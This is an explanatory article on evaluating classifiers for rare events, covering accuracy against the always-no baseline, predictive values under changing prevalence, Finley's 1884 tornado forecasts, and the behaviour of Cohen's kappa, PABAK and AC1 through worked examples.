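# Evaluating classifiers for rare events: accuracy, kappa, prevalence and the meaning of a positive result

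## The four counts behind every measure

A binary classifier sorts cases into those that have some condition and those that do not. Examples include a blood test for a disease, a spam filter, a bank's fraud detector, and a language model that reads transcripts and marks the unsafe ones. To evaluate a classifier, someone runs it on cases whose true class they already know and compares its answers with the truth. This comparison yields four counts. The usual measures of performance, such as accuracy, precision and recall, are all calculated from these counts and differ mainly in which ones go into the denominator.

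The denominator matters most when the condition is rare, and people build many classifiers to find very rare things. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 461,818 women, of whom 6.2 in every 1,000 were diagnosed with breast cancer. The EBA and ECB, the European Union's banking regulator and central bank, counted about 15 frauds per 100,000 card payments for 2024 in their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Test sets often contain a much higher share of positive cases. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* drew on 220 women, of whom 85 had cancer, and the test set for the spam detector in *Johnny Still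 Receives Spam SMS* (2026) was split evenly between spam and legitimate messages.

### From a score to a yes or no

Most classifiers give each case a numerical score, then flag the cases that score at or above a decision threshold.

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) uses data on 2,162 men who had prostate biopsies at one institution. The score is PSA density, which is the blood level of a protein the prostate makes divided by the volume of the gland. At a threshold of 0.08, the test flags 98% of the men who have clinically significant cancer but correctly clears only 16% of those who do not. Raising the threshold to 0.15 changes those figures to 72% and 57%, and lowering it to 0.05 changes them to 99.6% and 3%. The men and their scores stay the same, so each set of counts describes the classifier at only one threshold. A paper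 that reports the counts without the threshold has not fully specified the test it evaluated.

Evaluators establish the true condition with a reference standard, the procedure whose result they accept as correct. For PSA density, this is the biopsy. Medical writers used to call it the gold standard, but according to *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, "reference standard" has become more common because of doubts about the validity of these benchmarks. Monaghan and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that the biopsy is always right.

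That assumption is harder to make when the reference standard is a person's judgment. OpenAI had clinicians rate its models' responses to people in distress as desirable or undesirable, and the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If a classifier were scored against one clinician's ratings, some of its "errors" would be correct by another's, because "truly positive" always means positive according to the reference standard.

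### Ten thousand cases in one table

An invented classifier is tested on 10,000 cases, 100 of which have the condition. It flags 80 of those 100 and misses 20. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 cases without the condition.

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 495 (false positives) | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 9,405 (true negatives) | 9,425 |
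| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Medical papers sometimes label the cells with letters, as in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, where *a* is true positives, *b* false positives, *c* false negatives and *d* true negatives. Machine-learning papers call the table a confusion matrix. The two fields also use different names for the same fractions.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
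|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (base rate) | Share of all cases that truly have the condition | 100 / 10,000 | 1% |
| Sensitivity (recall, true-positive rate) | Share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Specificity | Share of truly negative cases that it leaves unflagged | 9,405 / 9,900 | 95% |
| False-positive rate | Share of truly negative cases that it flags | 495 / 9,900 | 5% |
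| Positive predictive value (PPV, precision) | Share of flagged cases that are truly positive | 80 / 575 | 13.9% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of unflagged cases that are truly negative | 9,405 / 9,425 | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that it gets right | (80 + 9,405) / 10,000 | 94.9% |
| Youden's J | Sensitivity plus specificity minus one | 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 | 0.75 |

Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, so Youden's J equals sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, here 80% minus 5%. It measures how much more likely the classifier is to flag a positive case than a negative one. A rule that flagged cases by tossing a coin would, on average, flag the same share of both classes and have a J of zero. A perfect classifier has a J of one.

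Accuracy takes a little more unpacking. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, a tutorial that happens to use these same four counts for one of its examples, write it as an average of sensitivity and specificity in which each class weighs as much as its share of the cases:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

For the invented classifier that is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.008 + 0.9405. The positives, which are the reason anyone built the classifier, contribute less than one percentage point of the 94.85. If the classifier had missed all 100 of them and behaved the same way on the negatives, its accuracy would still have been 94.05%. (A rule that never flags anything does better than either, at 99%.)

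The formula also gives a quick check on published figures. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it must fall between them. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a report with a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.95, which no single table can produce. The experiment may still be sound, since the figures may come from different test sets or from averages over several runs, but they should not be presented together.

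### Starting from the truth or from the answer

Sensitivity and PPV have the same numerator, the 80 true positives. The denominator for sensitivity is the 100 cases that have the condition, and for PPV it is the 575 cases that the classifier flagged. Sensitivity and specificity each use the counts in one column of the table, while PPV and NPV each use the counts in one row.

The person using a classifier nearly always knows the row of the table, which is the classifier's result, but not the column, which is the true state. A doctor with a positive test result, for example, does not yet know whether the patient has the disease. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Statistics Notes*, explain that sensitivity and specificity do not tell the doctor how likely the test is to be right about the patient, and that finding this out requires starting from the test result. A fraud analyst with a queue of blocked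 payments and a safety team with a folder of flagged conversations are in the same position.

Sensitivity and PPV are easy to confuse, partly because in many published studies the two figures are close. In Altman and Bland's liver scan data, 231 of the 258 patients with diseased livers had abnormal scans, a sensitivity of 89.5%. Of the 263 patients with abnormal scans, the same 231 had diseased livers, a PPV of 87.8%. Quoting one figure for the other would have given an error of less than two percentage points. But three quarters of those patients had liver disease. In the invented test set, where one case in a hundred is positive, the same mistake would mean reporting a PPV of 80% instead of 13.9%.

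The reason lies in what each denominator contains. A column holds one class only. Whatever happens to the number of negatives, the 100 positives are still there, and the classifier still flags 80 of them. A row holds both classes, in amounts that depend on how many of each there were to begin with. The flagged row contains 80% of the positives and 5% of the negatives, and 5% of 9,900 is a far bigger number than 80% of 100. Written out in counts:

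PPV = (sensitivity × positives) / (sensitivity × positives + false-positive rate × negatives)

With probabilities in place of the counts, this is Bayes' rule.

Because a row mixes the classes in this way, a PPV means little without the prevalence. At a threshold of 0.08, the PSA density test flagged 489 men with significant cancer and 1,400 without, for a PPV of 26%. Since 23% of the men in the study had significant cancer, a positive result raised the chance of it by only three percentage points. The invented classifier has a lower PPV, but a positive result from it raises the chance of being a case from 1% to 13.9%. Youden's J, which is calculated from rates within each true class, ranks the invented classifier higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.14 for PSA density at that threshold.

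NPV has the opposite weakness. An NPV of 99.8% is high mainly because 99% of the cases were negative to begin with. The classifier lowers the share of positives from 1 in 100 among all cases to about 1 in 470 among the cases it labels negative.

The table above has the truth in its columns, as most medical papers do, but scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, puts it in the rows. Someone who reads a table the wrong way round will compute PPV and call it sensitivity. EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, tells students in its course notes to check which convention a table follows before reading it. The worked example in those notes has 146 true positives, 51 false negatives and 47 false positives, which makes sensitivity 74% and PPV 76%, so a student could confuse the two without noticing. When positives are rare, the two figures are usually far apart,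 and the wrong one can look like a real finding about the classifier.

### Ten times as many negatives

Suppose the evaluator now adds 89,100 negatives of the same kind as the first 9,900 and changes nothing else. The classifier flags 5% of the new negatives, as it did of the old ones. The table below compares the results for both test sets and, in its first column, for a smaller one with 100 positives and 100 negatives.

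| | 100 negatives | 9,900 negatives | 99,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| False negatives | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| False positives | 5 | 495 | 4,950 |
| True negatives | 95 | 9,405 | 94,050 |
| Prevalence | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Youden's J | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| PPV | 94.1% | 13.9% | 1.6% |
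| NPV | 82.6% | 99.79% | 99.98% |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 94.85% | 94.98% |

The classifier and its error rates on positives and on negatives are the same in all three columns. On the balanced set, 94 of every 100 alarms are right, but on the largest set more than 98 of every 100 are wrong. The number of false alarms per true alarm rises in exact proportion to the number of negatives, from about 6 with 9,900 negatives to about 62 with 99,000.

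Baygin and colleagues sorted 22 measures by this property. They computed each measure on two tables with the same sensitivity and specificity, one at a prevalence of 10% and the other at 1%. Eleven measures changed, including accuracy, PPV, NPV and Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement beyond chance that evaluators often use to compare a classifier or a model judge with human raters. The other eleven stayed the same. If any of the measures that changed differs between two test sets, the difference may therefore come from the mix of cases alone.

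This arithmetic assumes that the extra negatives are of the same kind as the original ones. If they were harder to tell from positives, the false-positive rate would rise as well, and the classifier's behavior would change along with the mix of positives and negatives. Baygin and colleagues note that in real data the scores within each class rarely keep the same distribution when prevalence changes.

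Between the second column and the third, PPV fell from 13.9% to 1.6%, which would have made the classifier close to useless to anyone who had to work through its alarms. Yet its accuracy rose slightly, from 94.85% to 94.98%, because accuracy gets closer to specificity as positives become rarer.

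## Checking an accuracy figure against the rule that always says no

The formula for accuracy as a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity comes from splitting the correct answers by class:

accuracy = (positives / total) × (true positives / positives) + (negatives / total) × (true negatives / negatives)

The four fractions are, in order, prevalence, sensitivity, one minus prevalence and specificity. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, rearrange the terms:

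accuracy = specificity + prevalence × (sensitivity − specificity)

If a classifier's sensitivity and specificity are fixed, its accuracy changes linearly with prevalence. The invented classifier, which is 80% sensitive and 95% specific, has an accuracy of 0.95 − 0.15 × prevalence. That is 87.5% when half the cases are positive and 94.85% when one in a hundred is. A classifier with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity would also have an accuracy of 87.5% on the balanced set, but only 80.15% at a prevalence of 1%. Youden's J is 0.75 for both.

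At 1% prevalence, specificity has 99% of the weight in accuracy, so a fall in specificity from 95% to 94.8% would almost cancel the accuracy gained by finding all 100 positives instead of 80.

### True alarms against false alarms

A rule that answers "no" to every case has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%, so its accuracy is one minus the prevalence. This is 50% on the balanced set, far below the invented classifier's accuracy, but 99.0% at 1% prevalence, more than four points above the classifier's.

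A classifier's answers differ from the always-no rule's only where it raises an alarm. Each true alarm corrects one of the rule's wrong answers, and each false alarm replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A classifier therefore beats the rule on accuracy only if its true alarms outnumber its false ones, which means its PPV is above 50%. The invented classifier raises 80 true alarms and 495 false ones, so it gets 415 more answers wrong than the rule in 10,000 cases, and its accuracy is 94.85% rather than 99.0%.

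With its present error rates, the classifier would match the accuracy of the always-no rule at a prevalence of 0.05 / (0.80 + 0.05), or 5.9%. To be more accurate than that rule at 1% prevalence while still finding 80 positives, it would need fewer than 80 false alarms among the 9,900 negatives, a specificity above 99.2%.

If a classifier is less accurate than the always-no rule, most of its alarms are false. It can still be worth running if someone can check the alarms easily.

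### Finley's tornado forecasts

In July 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day from March to May, he had marked each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States as favorable or unfavorable for them. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
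|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley scored himself by the percentage of his forecasts that were correct, which was 2,708 out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that anyone could do better "without any study of the meteorological record". Forecasting no tornado every time would have been correct 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

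Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reprints the opening of the reply, in which Gilbert praises the forecasts as progress and objects only to the scoring, which treated forecasts of a rare event and forecasts of its absence as equally difficult. Gilbert added that the uniform "no" beat Finley in every period Finley had published. Murphy's monthly counts confirm this for March, April and May as a whole, but not for the eight-hour forecasts for May. In those, Finley forecast a tornado ten times and was right eight times, so he scored 98.6% against 97.5% for the uniform "no".

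Some of the 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts. Finley wrote that his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, so a tornado he had forecast would have counted as a false alarm if nobody reported it.

Gilbert's reply and the papers that followed it proposed other scores, most of which later writers reinvented under new names.

| Score | Calculation on Finley's counts | Finley | Always "no" | Later names |
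|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert's ratio of verification (1884) | 28 / (28 + 72 + 23) | 0.228 | 0 | Threat score, critical success index, Jaccard index |
| Gilbert's ratio of success (1884) | The same, less the 1.8 hits expected by chance, above and below the line | 0.216 | 0 | Gilbert skill score, equitable threat score |
| Peirce's score (1884) | 28 / 51 − 72 / 2,752 | 0.523 | 0 | True skill statistic, Youden's J |
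| Doolittle's first score (1885) | 0.523 × (28 / 100 − 23 / 2,703) | 0.142 | Undefined | Squared correlation coefficient |
| Doolittle's second score (1888) | Accuracy corrected for chance agreement | 0.355 | 0 | Heidke skill score, Cohen's kappa |

The always-no rule scores zero on all of these measures, while Finley scores above zero. His scores vary widely because the measures capture different things. Peirce, a philosopher and logician, compared the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast with the share of occasions without a tornado on which he raised a false alarm. Gilbert's first ratio leaves out the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado.

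The mathematician M. H. Doolittle saw little value in his own second score. He held that averages of such different kinds of forecast were worthless, and that removing chance from them "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen doubted that any single number was enough and preferred to list what happened after each kind of forecast. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts and 0.9% of his other forecasts, while the overall rate was 1.8%. Someone deciding whether to take shelter could use these rates, but could not work them out from the accuracy figures alone, which were 96.6% for Finley and 98.2% for always forecasting no tornado.

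The newer scores can also be misread. Finley's tornado forecasts have an odds ratio of about 45, which means that the odds of a tornado were about 45 times higher after a "tornado" forecast than after a "no tornado" forecast. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from the Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR, computes this ratio but explains it as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit rather than a false alarm. Those odds are 28 to 72 in the table.

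### Two recent classifiers

Rodriguez-Ramos (2026), in *Automating the Expert Eye*, trained a neural network to sort recordings from experiments that pull single molecules apart. Only 13 of the 970 recordings in the test set showed the rare unfolding pattern of interest. The network found 12 of them and raised 77 false alarms, so its accuracy was 92.0%, compared with 98.7% for always answering "no". But the network reduced the number of recordings a person had to inspect from 970 to 89 while missing only one event, whereas always answering "no" would have left none to inspect and missed all 13.

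A classifier can have a respectable accuracy and still miss many of the rare cases. Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers*, sort heartbeats from electrocardiograms (ECGs) into one normal and three abnormal classes. Their best accuracy is 94.41%, but they warn that calling every beat normal would already score 89.81%, so they also report results for each class.

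The 89.81% should be 88.6%, because the paper's table of test results contains 43,761 normal beats out of 49,400. The higher figure fits the training set, so the paper seems to have swapped the two. One of the networks, with an accuracy of 93.5% over the four classes, labeled 1,875 of the 5,639 abnormal beats in the same table as normal. It identified five of the 388 fusion beats, in which a normal and an abnormal beat merge.

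The next table sets these cases beside the earlier ones, with the three abnormal classes of heartbeat merged into one.

| | Positives | True alarms | False alarms | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented classifier | 100 of 10,000 | 80 | 495 | 80% | 94.9% | 99.0% |
| Finley's forecasts | 51 of 2,803 | 28 | 72 | 55% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Rodriguez-Ramos | 13 of 970 | 12 | 77 | 92% | 92.0% | 98.7% |
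| Mommen and colleagues | 5,639 of 49,400 | 3,764 | 1,204 | 67% | 93.8% | 88.6% |

Finley has the highest accuracy of the four even though he missed almost half of his positives, and the classifier that found the largest share of its positives has the lowest accuracy.

### Checking a published accuracy

The check takes a few minutes when a paper gives its class counts:

1. Find the share of the test set that belongs to the most common class.
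2. Take that share as the accuracy of the trivial rule, and compare the reported accuracy with it. If positives are the majority, the trivial rule is "always yes". With more than two classes, it is "always the most common one".
3. Look for sensitivity and specificity, or the share correct in each class. The always-no rule cannot hide here, since its sensitivity is zero.

Some papers give accuracy, sensitivity and specificity but leave out the class counts. The accuracy formula, solved for prevalence, then supplies the missing share:

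prevalence = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity)

Grunau and Linn use textbook data on an exercise stress test for coronary disease, with a sensitivity of 60.35%, a specificity of 91.06% and an accuracy of 71.14%. The formula gives a prevalence of 19.92 / 30.71, or 64.9%, which matches the study's 227 patients with the disease out of 350. Always answering "yes" would have been right for 64.9% of these patients, about six points less than the test. In a group where only 5% have the disease, Grunau and Linn put the test's accuracy at 89%, while always answering "no" would be right for 95%.

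Rounding can make the calculation useless. The formula divides by the difference between sensitivity and specificity, so a small difference magnifies any rounding error. Baygin and colleagues work through an example with an accuracy of 0.83, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. These figures imply a prevalence of 20%, but if each may be off by up to half a unit in its last digit, the prevalence could be anywhere from 13.3% to 26.7%. With an accuracy of 0.90, a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.90, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

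When events are rare, accuracy is so close to specificity that rounding can hide the difference, even if sensitivity and specificity are far apart. If a paper gave the invented classifier's figures in whole percentages (accuracy 95%, sensitivity 80%, specificity 95%), the formula would give a prevalence of zero. Allowing for rounding, the true prevalence could be as high as 6.7%. Since the classifier is more accurate than the always-no rule only when prevalence is above 5.9%, a reader could not tell which was more accurate. With figures given to one decimal place, the upper limit falls to 1.3%.

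The figures used in the formula must also all come from the same table of counts. In one example from Baygin and colleagues, figures averaged over several rounds of testing imply a prevalence of 21.3%, although the true value is 20%.

If the class counts are known, a stricter check is possible, because the number of correct answers in each class must be a whole number. With 50 positives and 150 negatives, a sensitivity of 0.84 means 42 correct and a specificity of 0.94 means 141 correct, so accuracy must be 183 / 200, or 0.915. A reported accuracy of 0.9133 cannot be right, even though it looks plausible. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, extend this kind of test to 20 common measures.

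### When accuracy is the right measure

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, identify two assumptions behind accuracy: that a false positive and a false negative are equally serious, and that the test set has the same mix of cases as the population where the classifier will be used. When both hold, accuracy measures what the user cares about, the share of decisions that will be right, and a classifier that scores below the always-no rule is the worse choice.

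*Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing*, a paper on coronavirus antibody tests, defends accuracy on these grounds, arguing that a test's first task is to classify samples correctly and that sensitivity and specificity matter only as means to that end. It weights accuracy by the prevalence in the population, so the argument meets the second condition, but the first must also hold.

Misses and false positives are seldom equally harmful when the event is rare. People look for rare events because missing one does serious harm, and they accept extra checking to avoid it. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) argues that in fields such as financial supervision and reliability engineering, the harm from a miss grows roughly in inverse proportion to the event's prevalence. Under that assumption, the quantity to minimize is approximately the miss rate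 plus the false-positive rate, which equals one minus Youden's J. The assumption does not suit every classifier, since a missed spam message does its reader the same harm however rare spam is.

A test set with the same share of positives as real use is hard to build. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, and at that rate an evaluator would have to label about a million messages to collect 100 positives. Most evaluators collect positives separately, so the prevalence in their test set depends on how they collected the cases.

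The prevalence chosen for a test set can decide whether a classifier is more accurate than the always-no rule. Rodriguez-Ramos built the test set of 970 recordings to have a prevalence of 1.3%, using a collection in which 8.6% of recordings showed the pattern. If its error rates stayed the same, the network's accuracy would be 92.0% at either prevalence, because its sensitivity and specificity are almost equal. The always-no rule would score 98.7% on the test set, well above the network, but 91.4% on the full collection, slightly below it.

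## Reading a kappa value when positives are rare

Doolittle's second score for Finley's tornado forecasts was accuracy corrected for chance agreement. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced the same statistic, now called Cohen's kappa, in 1960 to measure how far two judges agree when they sort the same people into categories. The main machine-learning packages for Python and R now include it, and many researchers use it to score classifiers (Delgado and Tibau, 2019, *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*).

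### Observed agreement and chance agreement

Observed agreement is the share of cases on which two sets of labels match. When one set is the true labels and the other is a classifier's output, observed agreement is the same as accuracy, which is 94.85% for the invented classifier.

Chance agreement is how often the labels would match if each set kept its totals but had nothing to do with the other. In the invented test set, 1% of cases are positive and the classifier flags 5.75%. Unrelated labels with these totals would both be positive in 0.01 × 0.0575 of cases and both negative in 0.99 × 0.9425, which adds up to 93.365%. Kappa divides the agreement gained beyond chance by the most that could be gained:

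kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.9485 − 0.93365) / (1 − 0.93365) = 0.22

Chance alone would give 9,336.5 correct classifications in the 10,000 cases. The classifier gets 9,485 right, which is 148.5 more than chance out of a possible 663.5. A kappa of one means perfect agreement, zero means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

The role of prevalence is easier to see if the formula is rewritten. Let π be the prevalence, q the share of cases flagged and J Youden's J. True positives make up π × sensitivity of all cases, and chance would give πq. Since q equals π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false-positive rate, the difference comes to π(1 − π)J. True negatives exceed chance by the same amount (74.25 cases each in the example), so the numerator is twice that:

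kappa = 2π(1 − π)J / [q(1 − π) + (1 − q)π]

The denominator is the probability that two unrelated labels would differ, which is one minus chance agreement.

### One classifier at four prevalences

Everything in the formula except J changes with prevalence. The table gives the invented classifier's results with its error rates unchanged. The last column is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

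| Prevalence | Share flagged | Accuracy | Chance agreement | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.5% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 5.75% | 94.9% | 93.4% | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 95.0% | 94.8% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Kappa equals J when half the cases are positive, and also when the classifier flags exactly as many cases as there are positives. This classifier does so at a prevalence of 20%, and its kappa stays between 0.75 and 0.77 from there up to 50%. Below 20%, it flags more cases than there are positives, and kappa drops. At 1%, it flags almost six cases for every actual positive.

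A low kappa for a rare event therefore often indicates false alarms, and small changes in specificity change kappa a lot. Baygin and colleagues work through a table with 10% prevalence, 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, for which kappa is 0.53. At the same prevalence and sensitivity, the invented classifier has 95% specificity and a kappa of 0.68, although its J is only 0.05 higher.

The F1 column stays close to kappa at low prevalence because the two measures become almost the same calculation. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more informative than Cohen's kappa*, write kappa in terms of the four counts, with TP, FP, FN and TN for true and false positives and negatives:

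kappa = 2(TP × TN − FP × FN) / [(TP + FP)(FP + TN) + (TP + FN)(FN + TN)]

If TN grows while the other three counts stay the same, the terms without TN become negligible, TN cancels out, and kappa approaches 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is F1. In practice, more negatives also bring more false positives, so the invented classifier's kappa and F1 both fall toward zero, and the ratio of kappa to F1 approaches J divided by sensitivity, or about 94%.

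Chicco and colleagues also note that correcting F1 for chance gives kappa, just as correcting accuracy does. The invented classifier has an accuracy of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.24, but both become 0.22 after the correction.

### High agreement, low kappa

In 1990 the clinical researchers Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa. The table below gives results for four pairs of raters, each judging 100 cases. The first two columns show the first paradox and the last two show the second.

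| | Balanced | Skewed | Similar totals | Different totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters "yes" | 40 | 80 | 45 | 25 |
| Only the first "yes" | 9 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Only the second "yes" | 6 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Both raters "no" | 45 | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 78% | 54% | 46% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

In the first pair of columns, the raters agree on 85 cases in both, but kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.32 when most of the cases are "yes". Two raters who each say "yes" about 90% of the time will often agree even if neither looks at the cases, so kappa discounts more of their agreement as chance. Swapping "yes" and "no" leaves kappa unchanged, so kappa also falls when "yes" is rare.

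*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) gives a clinical example. Two rheumatologists read 46 radiographs for signs that a disease has progressed, and they agree on 38. Kappa is 0.63 if they see progression in 37% of the radiographs, but no more than 0.47 if they see it in 80% and still agree on 38.

The second paradox concerns raters who use the categories at different rates. In the third column, one rater says "yes" 60 times and the other 70 times. In the fourth column, the totals are 60 and 30, so the raters plainly apply different standards, yet kappa is twice as high. Matthijs Warrens proved in *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) that, in general, at a fixed level of agreement, kappa is lower for raters with similar totals than for raters with different totals.

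This property is awkward when kappa compares two raters, but it is useful when kappa scores a classifier against the truth on a rare event, because at a fixed accuracy the classifier that flags more cases also misses fewer positives. The invented classifier makes 515 errors and has a kappa of 0.22. A classifier that found all 100 positives and raised 515 false alarms would have the same accuracy and a kappa of 0.27, while one that found none and raised 415 false alarms would have the same accuracy and a kappa of −0.02.

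### When a worse classifier scores higher

More seriously, Delgado and Tibau argue that kappa can rise as a classifier gets worse. In their simplest case, the classifier gets one case right in each class and makes one error of one kind, while the number of errors of the other kind grows. For a rare event, this could mean that the classifier finds one of two positives, correctly clears one negative and falsely flags all the other negatives. Kappa then rises from −0.21 with 4 false alarms to −0.02 with 100.

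Kappa rises because chance agreement falls sharply along with observed agreement. With 100 false alarms, the classifier flags nearly every case, although nearly every case is negative. If its labels were unrelated to the true ones but had the same totals, the two would match in only 4% of cases. They actually match in 2%, so kappa is only slightly below zero.

In one of Delgado and Tibau's three-class examples, kappa rises from −0.35 to −0.02 as the errors become concentrated in a single cell of the table. Over the same range, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which for two classes is the ordinary correlation between true and predicted labels, falls from −0.51 to −0.97. They conclude that kappa should no longer be used to compare classifiers.

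The examples support a weaker claim, because every reversal in them happens at kappas below zero, among classifiers that do worse than chance, and nobody chooses between such classifiers by kappa. The true classes also grow as errors are added, so the examples compare results on different test sets. On a single two-class test set, where the numbers of positives and negatives are fixed, correcting any error raises kappa. This follows from differentiating the formula for kappa written in terms of counts. A classifier that finds more positives and raises fewer false alarms than another on the same data therefore cannot have a lower kappa.

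### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Many papers describe kappa in words using a scale from Landis and Koch: up to 0.20 is slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide.

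On this scale, the invented classifier's agreement with the truth is substantial at a prevalence of 50% or 10%, fair at 1% and slight at 0.1%, although its error rates never change. A much better classifier, with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, has a kappa of 0.98 on a balanced set but only 0.16 at a prevalence of 0.1%, which also rates as "slight".

To reach a "substantial" kappa at 1% prevalence while still finding 80 of the 100 positives, the invented classifier could raise at most 80 false alarms instead of 495. That is a demanding standard, and whether it is the right one depends on the consequences of a false alarm. The verbal scale does not account for those consequences or for prevalence.

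### PABAK and AC1

The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993, keeps the form of kappa but changes its chance term. For two categories, it fixes chance agreement at one half whatever the category totals are, so PABAK equals 2 × observed agreement − 1. Delgado and Tibau report that Byrt, Bishop and Carlin meant it to accompany kappa, but some later papers use it alone.

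The statistician Kilem Gwet blamed the paradoxes on the way kappa calculates chance agreement and proposed a coefficient called AC1. For two categories, its chance term is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two raters' shares of "yes" answers. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that this term cannot exceed 0.5, even if some raters answer at random. As positives become rare, AC1's chance term falls toward zero, while kappa's can approach one.

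The always-no rule shows what these changes do at a prevalence of 1%:

| | Accuracy | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented classifier | 94.85% | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Always "no" | 99% | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Both repairs, PABAK and AC1, rank a rule that finds no positives above a classifier that finds 80 of every 100 positives. PABAK is accuracy on a different scale, so it always ranks two classifiers in the same order as accuracy does. AC1 has a more complicated formula but, with so few positives, subtracts almost nothing for chance agreement.

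AC1 also depends on prevalence. For the raters above, who agree on 85% of cases, AC1 rises from 0.70 in the balanced example to 0.81 in the skewed one, while kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.32. In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke stress that the two coefficients compare agreement with conceptually different things and respond to prevalence in completely different ways.

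Some studies nevertheless treat AC1 as a more stable version of kappa. *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, which checked patients' reports to Norway's tonsil surgery register, says AC1 is unaffected by unbalanced prevalence. It interprets both coefficients on the Landis and Koch scale, which runs from "slight" to "almost perfect", and relies on AC1 and raw agreement where they differ from kappa. But *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values cannot be compared and that the scale is inappropriate for AC1. On that scale, the always-no rule's AC1 of 0.99 would count as "almost perfect" agreement.

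### The case for kappa

Kappa gives the always-no rule a score of zero however rare the event is, as it did with Finley's forecasts. Accuracy, PABAK and AC1 give that rule a high score when the event is rare, which is the main reason to prefer kappa in such cases.

On this view, the first paradox is a correct result. If nearly all the agreement comes from cases that anyone would have labeled negative, it is weak evidence that two raters can pick out the same positives, or that a classifier can find the true ones. Chicco and colleagues, who prefer the MCC, still say that low values of kappa at high accuracy "are welcomed", since the classifiers in question are far from perfect.

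Werner Vach, a medical statistician, argued in *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter* (2005) that this dependence is not a defect. It follows from the decision to compare observed agreement with agreement expected by chance, because chance agreement depends on how common the categories are.

The argument holds for a kappa read within one population. At 1% prevalence, the hypothetical classifier's kappa of 0.22 reflects a real weakness, since most of its alarms are false. But the argument does not make kappas from different populations comparable. If two laboratories tested this same classifier at different prevalences and reported kappas of 0.75 and 0.22, a reader could easily conclude that the second laboratory had the worse classifier.

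### Two raters, or a classifier and the truth

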